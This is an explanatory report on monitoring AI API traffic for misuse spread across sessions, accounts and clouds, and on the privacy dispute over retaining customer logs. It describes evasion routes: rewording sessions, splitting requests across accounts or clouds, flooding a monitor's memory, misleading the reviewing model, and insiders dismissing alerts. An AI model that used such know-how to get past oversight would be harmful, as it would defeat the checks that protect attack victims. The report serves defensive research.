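As a harmless example, suppose an API host wants to know which of its users are planning a surprise party. On Monday a user asks for a cake recipe that serves 40. On Wednesday the same user asks which halls in town are free on the 14th, and on Friday asks for a message telling friends to keep a secret. Anyone who read all three requests would guess the purpose. A filter that checks each request separately could not identify it, because thousands of people send each of those requests for other reasons.

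Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write this as a pair of probabilities. Let *m* be a single message, τ everything that came before it, and *h* the hidden purpose:

P(*h* | *m*) ≈ 0, but P(*h* | τ, *m*) → 1

A harmful purpose is very unlikely given the message alone, but close to certain given the history too. The formula describes one conversation, but the same reasoning applies when the history is spread over several and the monitor can read only one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a spread-out attack in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), and in tests a standard monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack.

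Real attackers have used this gap too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and Brown and colleagues report that the company identified it by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. So a host with good logs can sometimes find such a campaign afterwards. Finding it while it is running requires stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with stored evidence from other requests, sessions or accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) called this a promising countermeasure, and several groups built and tested versions in 2026.

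### Why not read the whole log?

The obvious way to detect misuse spread over many sessions is to give a model every session at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 54 invented scenarios, 26 of them attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each scenario three ways: one session at a time, from the full log, and from a memory of the 50 messages that a ranking step rated highest. Azarafrooz then repeated the test after a second model reworded many of the attack sessions so that they no longer looked suspicious on their own.

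| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms on 14 difficult harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| A memory of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

On the reworded set, the model did no better reading the full log than reading the sessions separately. Every log fitted comfortably into the model's context window, so length limits can't explain this. In six of the reworded scenarios, the model flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but did not flag the full log. The ordinary work around the suspicious session probably made the log look like routine business with a few oddities. The short memory did better because it left most of that work out.

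These numbers are small, so the lead of six scenarios could shrink in a larger test. Azarafrooz also works for a security company, used one family of models and did not tune the prompts. Still, the result suggests that a host can't solve the problem just by keeping everything and buying a model with a longer context window, and that it also needs a way to choose what the model reads.

### A monitor that groups requests across accounts

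Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for a host with tens of thousands of users or more, any of whom might be one person with many accounts. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a classifier, reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The host can refuse a blatant request immediately.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
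3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious requests in order of score and discards duplicates. It becomes due for review once it holds enough requests above a set score and the highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
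5. If the cluster is due for review, or if the new request is fairly suspicious in its own right, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

In a hypothetical example, the host refuses any request scoring above 0.8 and reviews a cluster when its top three scores total more than 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. A standard monitor allows all three because each scores below 0.8. Their cluster totals 1.65, so the reviewing model reads them together.

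The monitor has to make this decision before the answer goes out, and it can't keep ordinary customers waiting. Brown and colleagues express the time spent on a request as:

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

The first term is the time taken to compute the suspicion score, which is about the same for every request. The second is the time taken to find the right cluster, including sorting the clusters by similarity. It grows with *M*, the number of clusters, and *d*, the length of an embedding. The last term is the time taken by the slow review, where *C* is the length of a review and *q* is 1 if the request is reviewed and 0 if it isn't. Most requests aren't reviewed, so this term is usually zero.

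The monitor does less work because it compares each request with clusters instead of with every earlier conversation. If a million conversations fell into 5,000 clusters, it would make 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch each time would take far more work, since that work grows with the square of their number. However, the host must keep some customers' requests to compare them with other customers' later ones, which not every contract allows.

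To test the monitor, the researchers hid their own attacks in a stream of benign conversations taken from public records of coding agents and web use. They ran one version with 10 benign conversations for every harmful one and another with 100. In one example of the 100-to-1 version, 272 harmful conversations were mixed with 27,200 benign ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times, with new benign conversations each time.

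Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which it wrongly refuses something. With the smaller background, the stateful monitor reached a recall of 81.1% to 87.2% with false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the standard monitor reached 75.0% at 2.72%. With the larger background and a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor's recall was 65.8% and the standard monitor's was 55%. The stateful monitor's best reported recall on that background was 85.0%, with a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor matched that recall only at a false-positive rate of 9.01%.

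Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the background traffic grows. Their main figures don't show by how much, because the false-positive rates differ between the two backgrounds. A narrowing is plausible because larger traffic contains more innocent requests that resemble the harmful ones and land in the same clusters.

With the larger background, the monitor's time to detection also fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of that gain may come from catching more attacks rather than catching each one sooner, because a missed attack counts at its full length. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even though a person who loses one request out of thirty may still have most of what they wanted.

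The delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. This is probably the most encouraging result for a host, because it means the host can compare accounts in real time and keep the service nearly as fast for almost everyone else.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, and they could see all its scores and clusters. They produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to fix both problems, and the final version checks a request against several related clusters at once.

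In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. People who write jailbreaks try many similar variants, often under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer.

The monitor did worse against attempts to mislead the reviewing model, catching 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Because that model makes the final decision, the missed sessions are a sizeable weakness. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem and that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

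### Recording what a user has obtained

Suspicion scores depend heavily on how a request is phrased, which the user controls. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) therefore tracks what users receive. Experts first list harmful projects and the components each one requires. A language model then reads the agent's output from each session, without the user's messages, and answers yes or no for every component on the list. Magnet combines the answers from all sessions under one user ID, and a component stays marked "yes" once any session has supplied it.

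Here is how it would work for the surprise party, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Session | Cake | Venue | Guest list | Secret invitation | Playlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday, about cakes again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has three of the five components. If the host has set its threshold at half, Magnet flags the user on Friday. Thursday's session didn't affect the count, and fifty sessions about football wouldn't either, so a user can't hide the evidence with unrelated chat. The flag also comes with a reason that a reviewer can check.

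Because entries are permanent, an honest customer is likely to collect more of them over time, a drawback the paper doesn't dwell on. A professional party planner would collect all five components in an ordinary week without planning a surprise. Many web developers make both login pages and email templates, which count towards Magnet's phishing category. A host could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to do so.

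Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together, much like Azarafrooz's short memory. They measured recall, precision (the share of flags that are correct), and F1, a single score that is high only when both precision and recall are high.

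| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (worked out from the other two) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is small, only five scenarios if half of them were attacks, as the percentages suggest.

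Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet is harder to fool than a detector with a short memory, because an attacker can flood a short memory with copies of one suspicious message and push out the rest. When they repeated one session's messages 25 times, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results in between were uneven, and at 15 copies the 20-message detector reached 71% and Magnet only 62%. Neither detector lost much when the researchers mixed in harmless sessions, although by the paper's argument the one with the short memory should have. The case for recording components instead of suspicious messages is plausible, but these tests don't settle it.

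The paper acknowledges that Magnet follows one user ID and assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt, so somebody who opened a second account would start with an empty record. If many people shared an account, as they do when a relay (an unauthorised reseller's server) passes their requests through it, Magnet would add up components that different people obtained. The tests covered two kinds of harm, and Magnet can find only projects that an expert has already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman also left out agents with persistent memory. They think such memory could give defenders a convenient place to look for evidence or give attackers another store to exploit.

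### Linking accounts to one person

A host could try to connect accounts through payment cards, devices or internet addresses, but Isak and Dressman leave this to future work. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead look for links between sessions in the traffic itself. They consider an organisation whose separate agents all send requests through a shared gateway. Their program scores each pair of sessions for similarity, based on the order in which the agents used tools and small writing habits in the prompts.

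The program achieved an AUC of 0.82. AUC here is the probability that a pair of sessions from the same attacker scores higher than a pair from different attackers, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors built to judge one session at a time, adapted to the same task, achieved about 0.5, so how dangerous two sessions look is almost no help in telling whether the same person was behind both.

Much of the 0.82 score comes from comparing writing style. The score dropped to 0.599 in a harder test, where the same attacker wrote in different styles and different attackers shared a style. Tool use alone scored 0.686 in that test, so including writing style lowered the score. On sessions run in real agent software, the score was between 0.66 and 0.71. The researchers didn't test an attacker who could see the scores and adjust to them.

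An analyst can use a score like this to choose which sessions to read side by side. Park and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, not for automatic blocking. They also warn that writing habits can identify people and teams, and that nobody should compare them across organisations' traffic without explicit rules. For a host with thousands of corporate customers, that restriction would remove much of the method's appeal.

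### Does the flag come in time?

A monitor can detect an attack too late to stop it. A benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 tests whether monitors flag attacks in time, using about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test detection across accounts, but it does cover tasks that a user splits over many requests. For each harmful transcript, the researchers mark a window that starts when the agent first commits to a harmful step and ends with the tool call that achieves the goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window.

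In a test of 17 monitor configurations, each was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Several monitors flagged more than 90% of the split-task attacks at some point, but those that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of cases. A monitor that read the entire conversation but judged the requested tasks instead did so in about 17% of cases, although it flagged 96% of the attacks overall.

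Nearly all of the mistimed flags came early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because an agent that stops before anything has gone wrong is a nuisance to its user. But a host that sends flags to a reviewer may want early ones. The researchers read 21 of the early flags, and in 20 of them the conversation already contained something harmful. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against using the monitors to block automatically than against using them to detect misuse.

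The monitors handled refusals badly. Most of those that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined the first harmful step. If a host counted such flags as evidence against an account, the account's record would include harm that the host's own model had already prevented.

### A million sessions

Even a small false-positive rate produces many false flags when nearly all traffic is harmless. The standard monitor in the study by Brown and colleagues caught essentially every attack that stayed within one context, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. At that rate, one million harmless sessions would produce 50,000 false flags. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person more than a thousand eight-hour days.

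The share of correct flags depends on how common misuse is, which no outsider knows. If 1,000 of the million sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of the other 999,000 (49,950 sessions), about one flag in 51 is correct. For half to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Magnet's precision of about 95% would fall in the same way if attackers were rarer. The published percentages fit a test with 168 attackers, of whom Magnet caught 126, and 168 harmless users, of whom it wrongly flagged 6, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. At the same rates, among a million users of whom 1,000 were attackers, Magnet would catch 750 attackers and wrongly flag about 35,700 harmless users, for a precision of about 2%. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores because benchmarks contain a far larger share of misuse than real traffic does.

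Stateful monitoring reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 1.47% false positive rate that Brown and colleagues report already includes the reviewing model's work, and it would still wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million benign conversations. In their example, about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations would be interrupted, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the stream. As Park and colleagues suggest, a host could use flags to decide what to examine next instead of refusing requests, but it would lose some of the speed that makes real-time monitoring worthwhile.

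False-positive rates also depend on which harmless traffic the researchers chose. In Azarafrooz's test, the model that read the full log raised no false alarms on 14 plainly innocent scenarios but 7 on the 14 difficult ones. Brown and colleagues took their background traffic from coding and web tasks, while a real host also serves professional security testers. The researchers' benchmark policy banned hacking exercises only to give the monitor something to detect, and they warned the reviewing model in its instructions that legitimate defensive work may be blocked. The false-positive rate among security testers could be several times higher than the published figures.

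Simulations are more reliable for comparing monitors. When two monitors process the same stream, any difference in their results comes from the monitors. Three groups using different data found that filtered evidence from several sessions catches attacks that checking each session separately misses. Simulations can also show how the resources a monitor needs grow with traffic and where a design breaks. They can't show what share of real attacks a host would catch, because the researchers wrote the simulated attacks. Azarafrooz says outright that scores on that benchmark don't support claims about rates in real traffic.

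Only a host has the traffic needed for a better test. Park and colleagues suggest using records from incidents investigators have already resolved, or attacks run by testers under controlled conditions. A host could send its own test campaigns through the live service, count how many the monitor caught, and have people check a random sample of the other flags. This would measure the monitor's false-positive rate and its recall on those campaigns, but reveal little about attackers who use methods the testers hadn't thought of.

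## Can use be monitored without the developer keeping customers' data?

A monitor that compares requests over days or weeks needs some record of earlier ones, and many large customers don't want the developer to have that record. A law firm that asks a model to summarise a client's papers has promised the client that it will control who sees them. Banks and hospitals have similar duties. These customers often buy zero data retention, under which the host can still filter each request as it arrives.

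### The dispute over 30 days

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, the most capable it offered, to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention. They could turn on retention for one workspace, a separately managed part of their account, and keep zero retention in the others.

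Under this rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private test questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. Anthropic still called retention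 "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it said it would keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse across requests without letting its staff read them. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which opened as a public beta on 23 November.

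OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It seems to have done neither by early December, though it may have added customers to its tests without announcing it.

From September until EFS was ready nearly three months later, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, even though it had called stored records essential in August. It presumably judged that known corporate customers posed little risk in the meantime. That may well have been right, but the exception suggests that commercial pressure also influenced how strictly Anthropic applied its retention rule.

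### How much does a monitor need to remember?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that some serious misuse is visible only across multiple requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic gives the example of a thief with a company's API key, who can send requests that look ordinary individually and stand out only when compared with the company's usual traffic.

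Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. In the operation, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Even under zero data retention, a developer can check each session separately, which caught roughly half of the attacks in Isak and Dressman's test and in Azarafrooz's reworded set.

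Some comparisons across requests don't need the text either. One of Anthropic's reasons for retention is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A host could often detect this by counting the requests its filter flagged from an account. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention contracts, so it could keep such a count after deleting the prompts. The text matters most when every request gets a low score, as each of Houze's questions might, because a host couldn't tell from the scores alone that the questions belonged together.

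In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. He concludes that the companies' actual disagreement is about how much original content the developer needs.

It is also unclear why Anthropic chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but did not justify that number. If an attacker waited more than a month between steps, the records of the first step could be gone before the second, though the victim may fix the weakness in the meantime.

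### What customers objected to

Anthropic says customers generally accepted the security argument but had trouble with Anthropic storing and reviewing their data. A company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance.

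These duties don't always forbid the developer from keeping customers' data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a contract that allows Anthropic to retain patients' information, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. For many customers, the obstacle is probably the work and risk of adding a vendor, which can be enough to stop a purchase. A government that wanted developers to keep records could reduce that work and risk by changing the rules.

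Customers also have reasons to avoid retention even if the developer behaves well, because attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, for example, the court made the company hold on to chats that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the developer.

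### Moving the records to the customer

EFS and Private Safety Processing both let software compare a customer's requests while keeping the text from the developer's staff. EFS is the better documented of the two. With all its protections switched on, it works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request, which still goes through the ordinary real-time safety checks.
2. The records go to the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer manages, and the temporary copies are deleted. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine that cites Anthropic's documentation, says the records can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
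3. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. On some clouds, the cloud company operates this software.
4. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't contain the prompts or answers.
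5. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, within seven calendar days on Anthropic's own platform.

Exame also reports that the customer's own staff can't read the sealed records directly, even though the customer manages the keys. A team reviewing a flagged transcript presumably needs its own copy or a controlled way to open the sealed one. The seal may make it harder for a dishonest customer to alter the records, but a customer who controls the storage could probably still delete them. Anthropic might notice that records were missing without knowing what they contained.

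OpenAI plans two versions of Private Safety Processing. In one, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of activity and its severity.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
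|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company through which the customer buys access | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the software looks for | Misuse across many requests | Serious misuse, stolen credentials and agents exceeding their instructions | Misuse across related requests and agents exceeding their authority |
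| How often it scans | Not published | "Occasional 15-minute scans" | Not published |
| Who is alerted | Anthropic | The customer, with a more limited alert to Anthropic | The customer, with a more limited alert to OpenAI |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved reviewers | The customer's team | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

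The phrase about 15-minute scans comes from *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* by Metz, who interviewed Jon Turow, head of safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. It could mean that a scan starts every 15 minutes or that each scan lasts that long. In either case, this layer of EFS reads records of requests the model has already answered, so it can only raise an alert afterwards, when an agent may have finished the job. The monitor built by Brown and colleagues, by contrast, could refuse the request that completed a suspicious pattern.

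Separate storage may also limit which requests the software can compare. Brown and colleagues' monitor grouped similar requests regardless of which account sent them. If EFS scans each customer's records separately, it could link two stolen keys belonging to one bank, but it might miss an attacker who used one key from each of two banks. Anthropic could compare the alerts from the two banks if the activity at each was suspicious enough to trigger one. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't specify whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

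### What the beta leaves out

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers the Messages API, the main channel for prompts and answers. An agent whose harness runs on the customer's computers can use this channel, and its shell commands, screen control and memory files can all fall within the arrangement. EFS doesn't automatically cover several features that store data on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic treats them differently:

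| Feature | What happens under EFS |
|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the harness | The service doesn't run sessions |
| Batch processing, where a customer submits many requests to be answered later | The API refuses new batches |
| Code execution on Anthropic's servers | The data falls outside EFS, and Anthropic may keep it for up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | The files fall outside EFS, and Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them or they expire |

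Anthropic warns customers not to assume that the API will block features that zero data retention doesn't cover. A company could therefore believe it is covered while its agent leaves customer records in a container on Anthropic's servers. Abdullahi reports that EFS also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, so a hospital may have to choose between EFS and Anthropic's contract for health data.

These limits encourage customers to run their own agents. That may be good for privacy, but Anthropic loses the complete session records it has when it runs the harness. Comparing more requests can't recover steps that never reached the API.

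Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, since US law requires it to report apparent cases. Anthropic's documentation says it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under a zero data retention arrangement, but doesn't explain how this applies to EFS. According to Help Net Security's account of the beta, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the records have moved to the customer's storage. A customer with strict duties would want the contract to state whether Anthropic can keep flagged records under EFS. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

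### When the customer reviews its own alerts

Suppose a thief uses a bank's API key to plan an attack on another company. Each request looks harmless on its own, but EFS connects three of them and sends the bank a Safety Case. The bank's security team checks which program sent the requests, finds no employee behind them and replaces the key. The bank is well placed to judge this because it knows its staff, systems and the work it has authorised. Anthropic might have mistaken the same requests for an approved security test.

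If the person planning the attack works in the bank's security team and handles the alerts, they can mark the case as an authorised test and report that to Anthropic, which can't read the transcripts to check. The same problem arises if the bank itself is behind the misuse. Under Anthropic's original rule, an approved outside reviewer could have opened the flagged conversation.

This is a serious weakness in principle, but its importance depends on who gets access to EFS. A large bank is much more likely to have its key stolen than to run a hacking operation, and it has other controls on its staff. A front company set up by criminals might have trouble qualifying. The weakness would matter more if Anthropic opened EFS to any business that asked.

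The developer can still suspend a customer it distrusts. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension Without Liability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's commercial terms, says Anthropic can cut off API access immediately for a range of reasons. OpenAI says it will use the alerts from Private Safety Processing to decide whether enforcement is necessary. But a developer that sees only a category and a severity level can't easily judge how reliable an alert is. Suspending a hospital because of a false alarm may interrupt legitimate work, while waiting for a customer's explanation gives a guilty customer more time.

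OpenAI would let customers share the relevant content to appeal, so innocent customers could clear their names. A customer who refused might be hiding something, or might be a law firm with no right to disclose its client's papers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false positives.

Honest customers also have to provide people to review the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. At the 1.47% false-positive rate from one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a company with 100,000 harmless conversations a month would receive about 1,470 false alerts, or roughly 70 every working day. EFS uses a different monitor and may group several conversations into one case, so reviewers could have far less to do. But if they fall behind, they could take days to reach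 a real alert, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the public beta, and Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped to develop it. Those customers can judge well whether the system fits their security and legal requirements, but they would not necessarily know how many attacks it missed. There is no known independent measure of how much misuse EFS or Private Safety Processing catches.

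### Hiding prompts while the model runs

Neither system hides the text from the developer's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because software has to unlock the records to scan them. Each prompt also has to be readable when the model answers it, wherever the customer stores it afterwards.

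OpenAI is testing a stronger form of privacy called private inference. Metz reports that it would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the company's technology processes them. The test is at the alpha stage, so customers can't yet rely on it.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes running safety checks on private data by combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets the customer's software verify which program is running there before it sends any data. The model and a safety filter could both run inside the protected area, where the filter could read a prompt, block a dangerous answer and send out a short alert without OpenAI's staff ever seeing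 the text.

Private inference can therefore still be monitored. A filter inside the protected area could check requests in real time, and could compare them with earlier ones if it had access to encrypted records. A customer would have more reason to trust this arrangement than a promise about staff conduct, because the customer's own software could check what was running there.

The arrangement would make it harder to correct mistakes and respond to new threats. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. In an appeal, OpenAI would have to review a decision without the evidence unless the customer disclosed it. During an attack, investigators might have an alert but no transcript. If OpenAI changed the filter to catch a new method, customers would need a way to verify the new version, and some might want to inspect it first.

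Unexpected kinds of misuse would also be harder to discover. OpenAI could recognise misuse of GPT-3 that it hadn't planned for because it could examine how people were using the model. With private inference, the filter would report the kinds of misuse its designers had defined, and OpenAI's staff would have much less chance to discover others.

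## Who can see and check requests that pass through clouds and routers?

A company can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, from a cloud company it already pays, or from a service that offers hundreds of models on one account. Using an intermediary is lawful and usually sensible, but it adds parties who can read, check or refuse requests. In some of these arrangements, the model's developer can't do any of these things.

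Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks an agent to fix a bug in the program that calculates premiums. The harness sends Claude the instruction, a list of tools and a code file, and Claude returns an edit. The request could reach Claude by any of four routes.

### Direct to the developer

On the simplest route, the insurer has an account with Anthropic. Anthropic knows who the customer is, runs the filters, keeps whatever logs the contract allows and can suspend the account.

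The company that bills the customer isn't always the one that hosts the model. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS log in and pay through AWS, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains that Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. For monitoring purposes, this is the same as using Anthropic's API directly.

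### Through a cloud company

On Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service, AWS itself hosts models from several developers. It runs each developer's models in accounts that the Bedrock team controls and the developer can't enter. Claude therefore answers the insurer's request without the request reaching Anthropic. Claude still refuses what Anthropic trained it to refuse, but Anthropic can't monitor the traffic.

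AWS took on much more of the monitoring during 2026. According to the June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers checked the traffic, no employee read it, and AWS stored neither prompts nor answers. AWS might share the classifiers' results with developers, but not the text. By October, AWS was keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review anything the classifiers flagged. For most OpenAI models, it kept only the flagged traffic, for automated analysis. AWS doesn't pass the stored text to developers. The October version no longer mentions sharing classifier results, although AWS may still do so.

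When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

Google and Microsoft also offer Claude. Anthropic says data stored under its 30-day rule stays in Google's cloud when customers use Google's Agent Platform. On Microsoft Foundry, customers turn retention on or off for a whole Azure subscription, so a company that wants zero retention for its other models needs a second subscription. *Who Reads Your Prompts*, a blog post by meshintelligence, reports that Google and Microsoft both send flagged prompts to human reviewers and that Google keeps flagged content for 90 days. The post also describes Bedrock's review as fully automated, which is out of date for Fable, so its other details may be out of date too.

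### Identical monitors on separate clouds

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which scan records that the customer stores, follow the same division. Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stay in its environment. According to Metz, the scanning software is still Anthropic's. Foundry customers are still waiting for the system.

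Anthropic promises equivalent controls on every cloud. This helps honest customers who want the same protection everywhere, but each cloud still has a separate monitor that adds up scores only for requests sent through that cloud. In the earlier example, three related requests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 trigger a review because their total exceeds 1.5. If the first and third go through Bedrock and the second goes through Google, the totals are 1.1 and 0.55, so neither host reviews the requests and Anthropic gets no alert.

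The cloud providers could send Anthropic something less revealing than the text, such as classifier scores or the embeddings that Brown and colleagues used to group requests. Scores alone wouldn't show that the requests belonged together. Embeddings might, but a bank could reasonably object that a detailed numerical description of a confidential document is also confidential.

### Through a router

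A router offers many models through one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) sets out what happens to a request on the way:

1. The router checks the key that it issued to the customer.
2. It picks one of its own accounts with a host and attaches that account's key to the request.
3. It forwards the request, passes the answer back and counts the tokens for billing.

Throughout this process the router holds the whole exchange as readable text, including the inputs and outputs of tools.

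The host usually sees the router's account instead of the insurer's, though the router could attach a safety identifier for each customer. If the host suspends the router's account for misuse, it also cuts off every innocent customer who shares it, so the host would probably ask the router to find the culprit first. The router can block one customer without affecting the rest.

OpenRouter, which thousands of programmers use, screens requests for child sexual abuse material, even when the customer has zero data retention. It also records data such as the number of tokens and the delay for each request, and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories. It keeps full prompts and answers only if the customer turns on logging, according to *Is OpenRouter safe?*, a guide from the AI company nexos.ai. But each host that OpenRouter forwards requests to sets its own storage rules.

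Many of the models on a router are open-weight, and small hosting companies often run them. In those cases, requests never reach the model's developer, and the only misuse checks are those that the router or the host chooses to run.

### Through the company's own gateway

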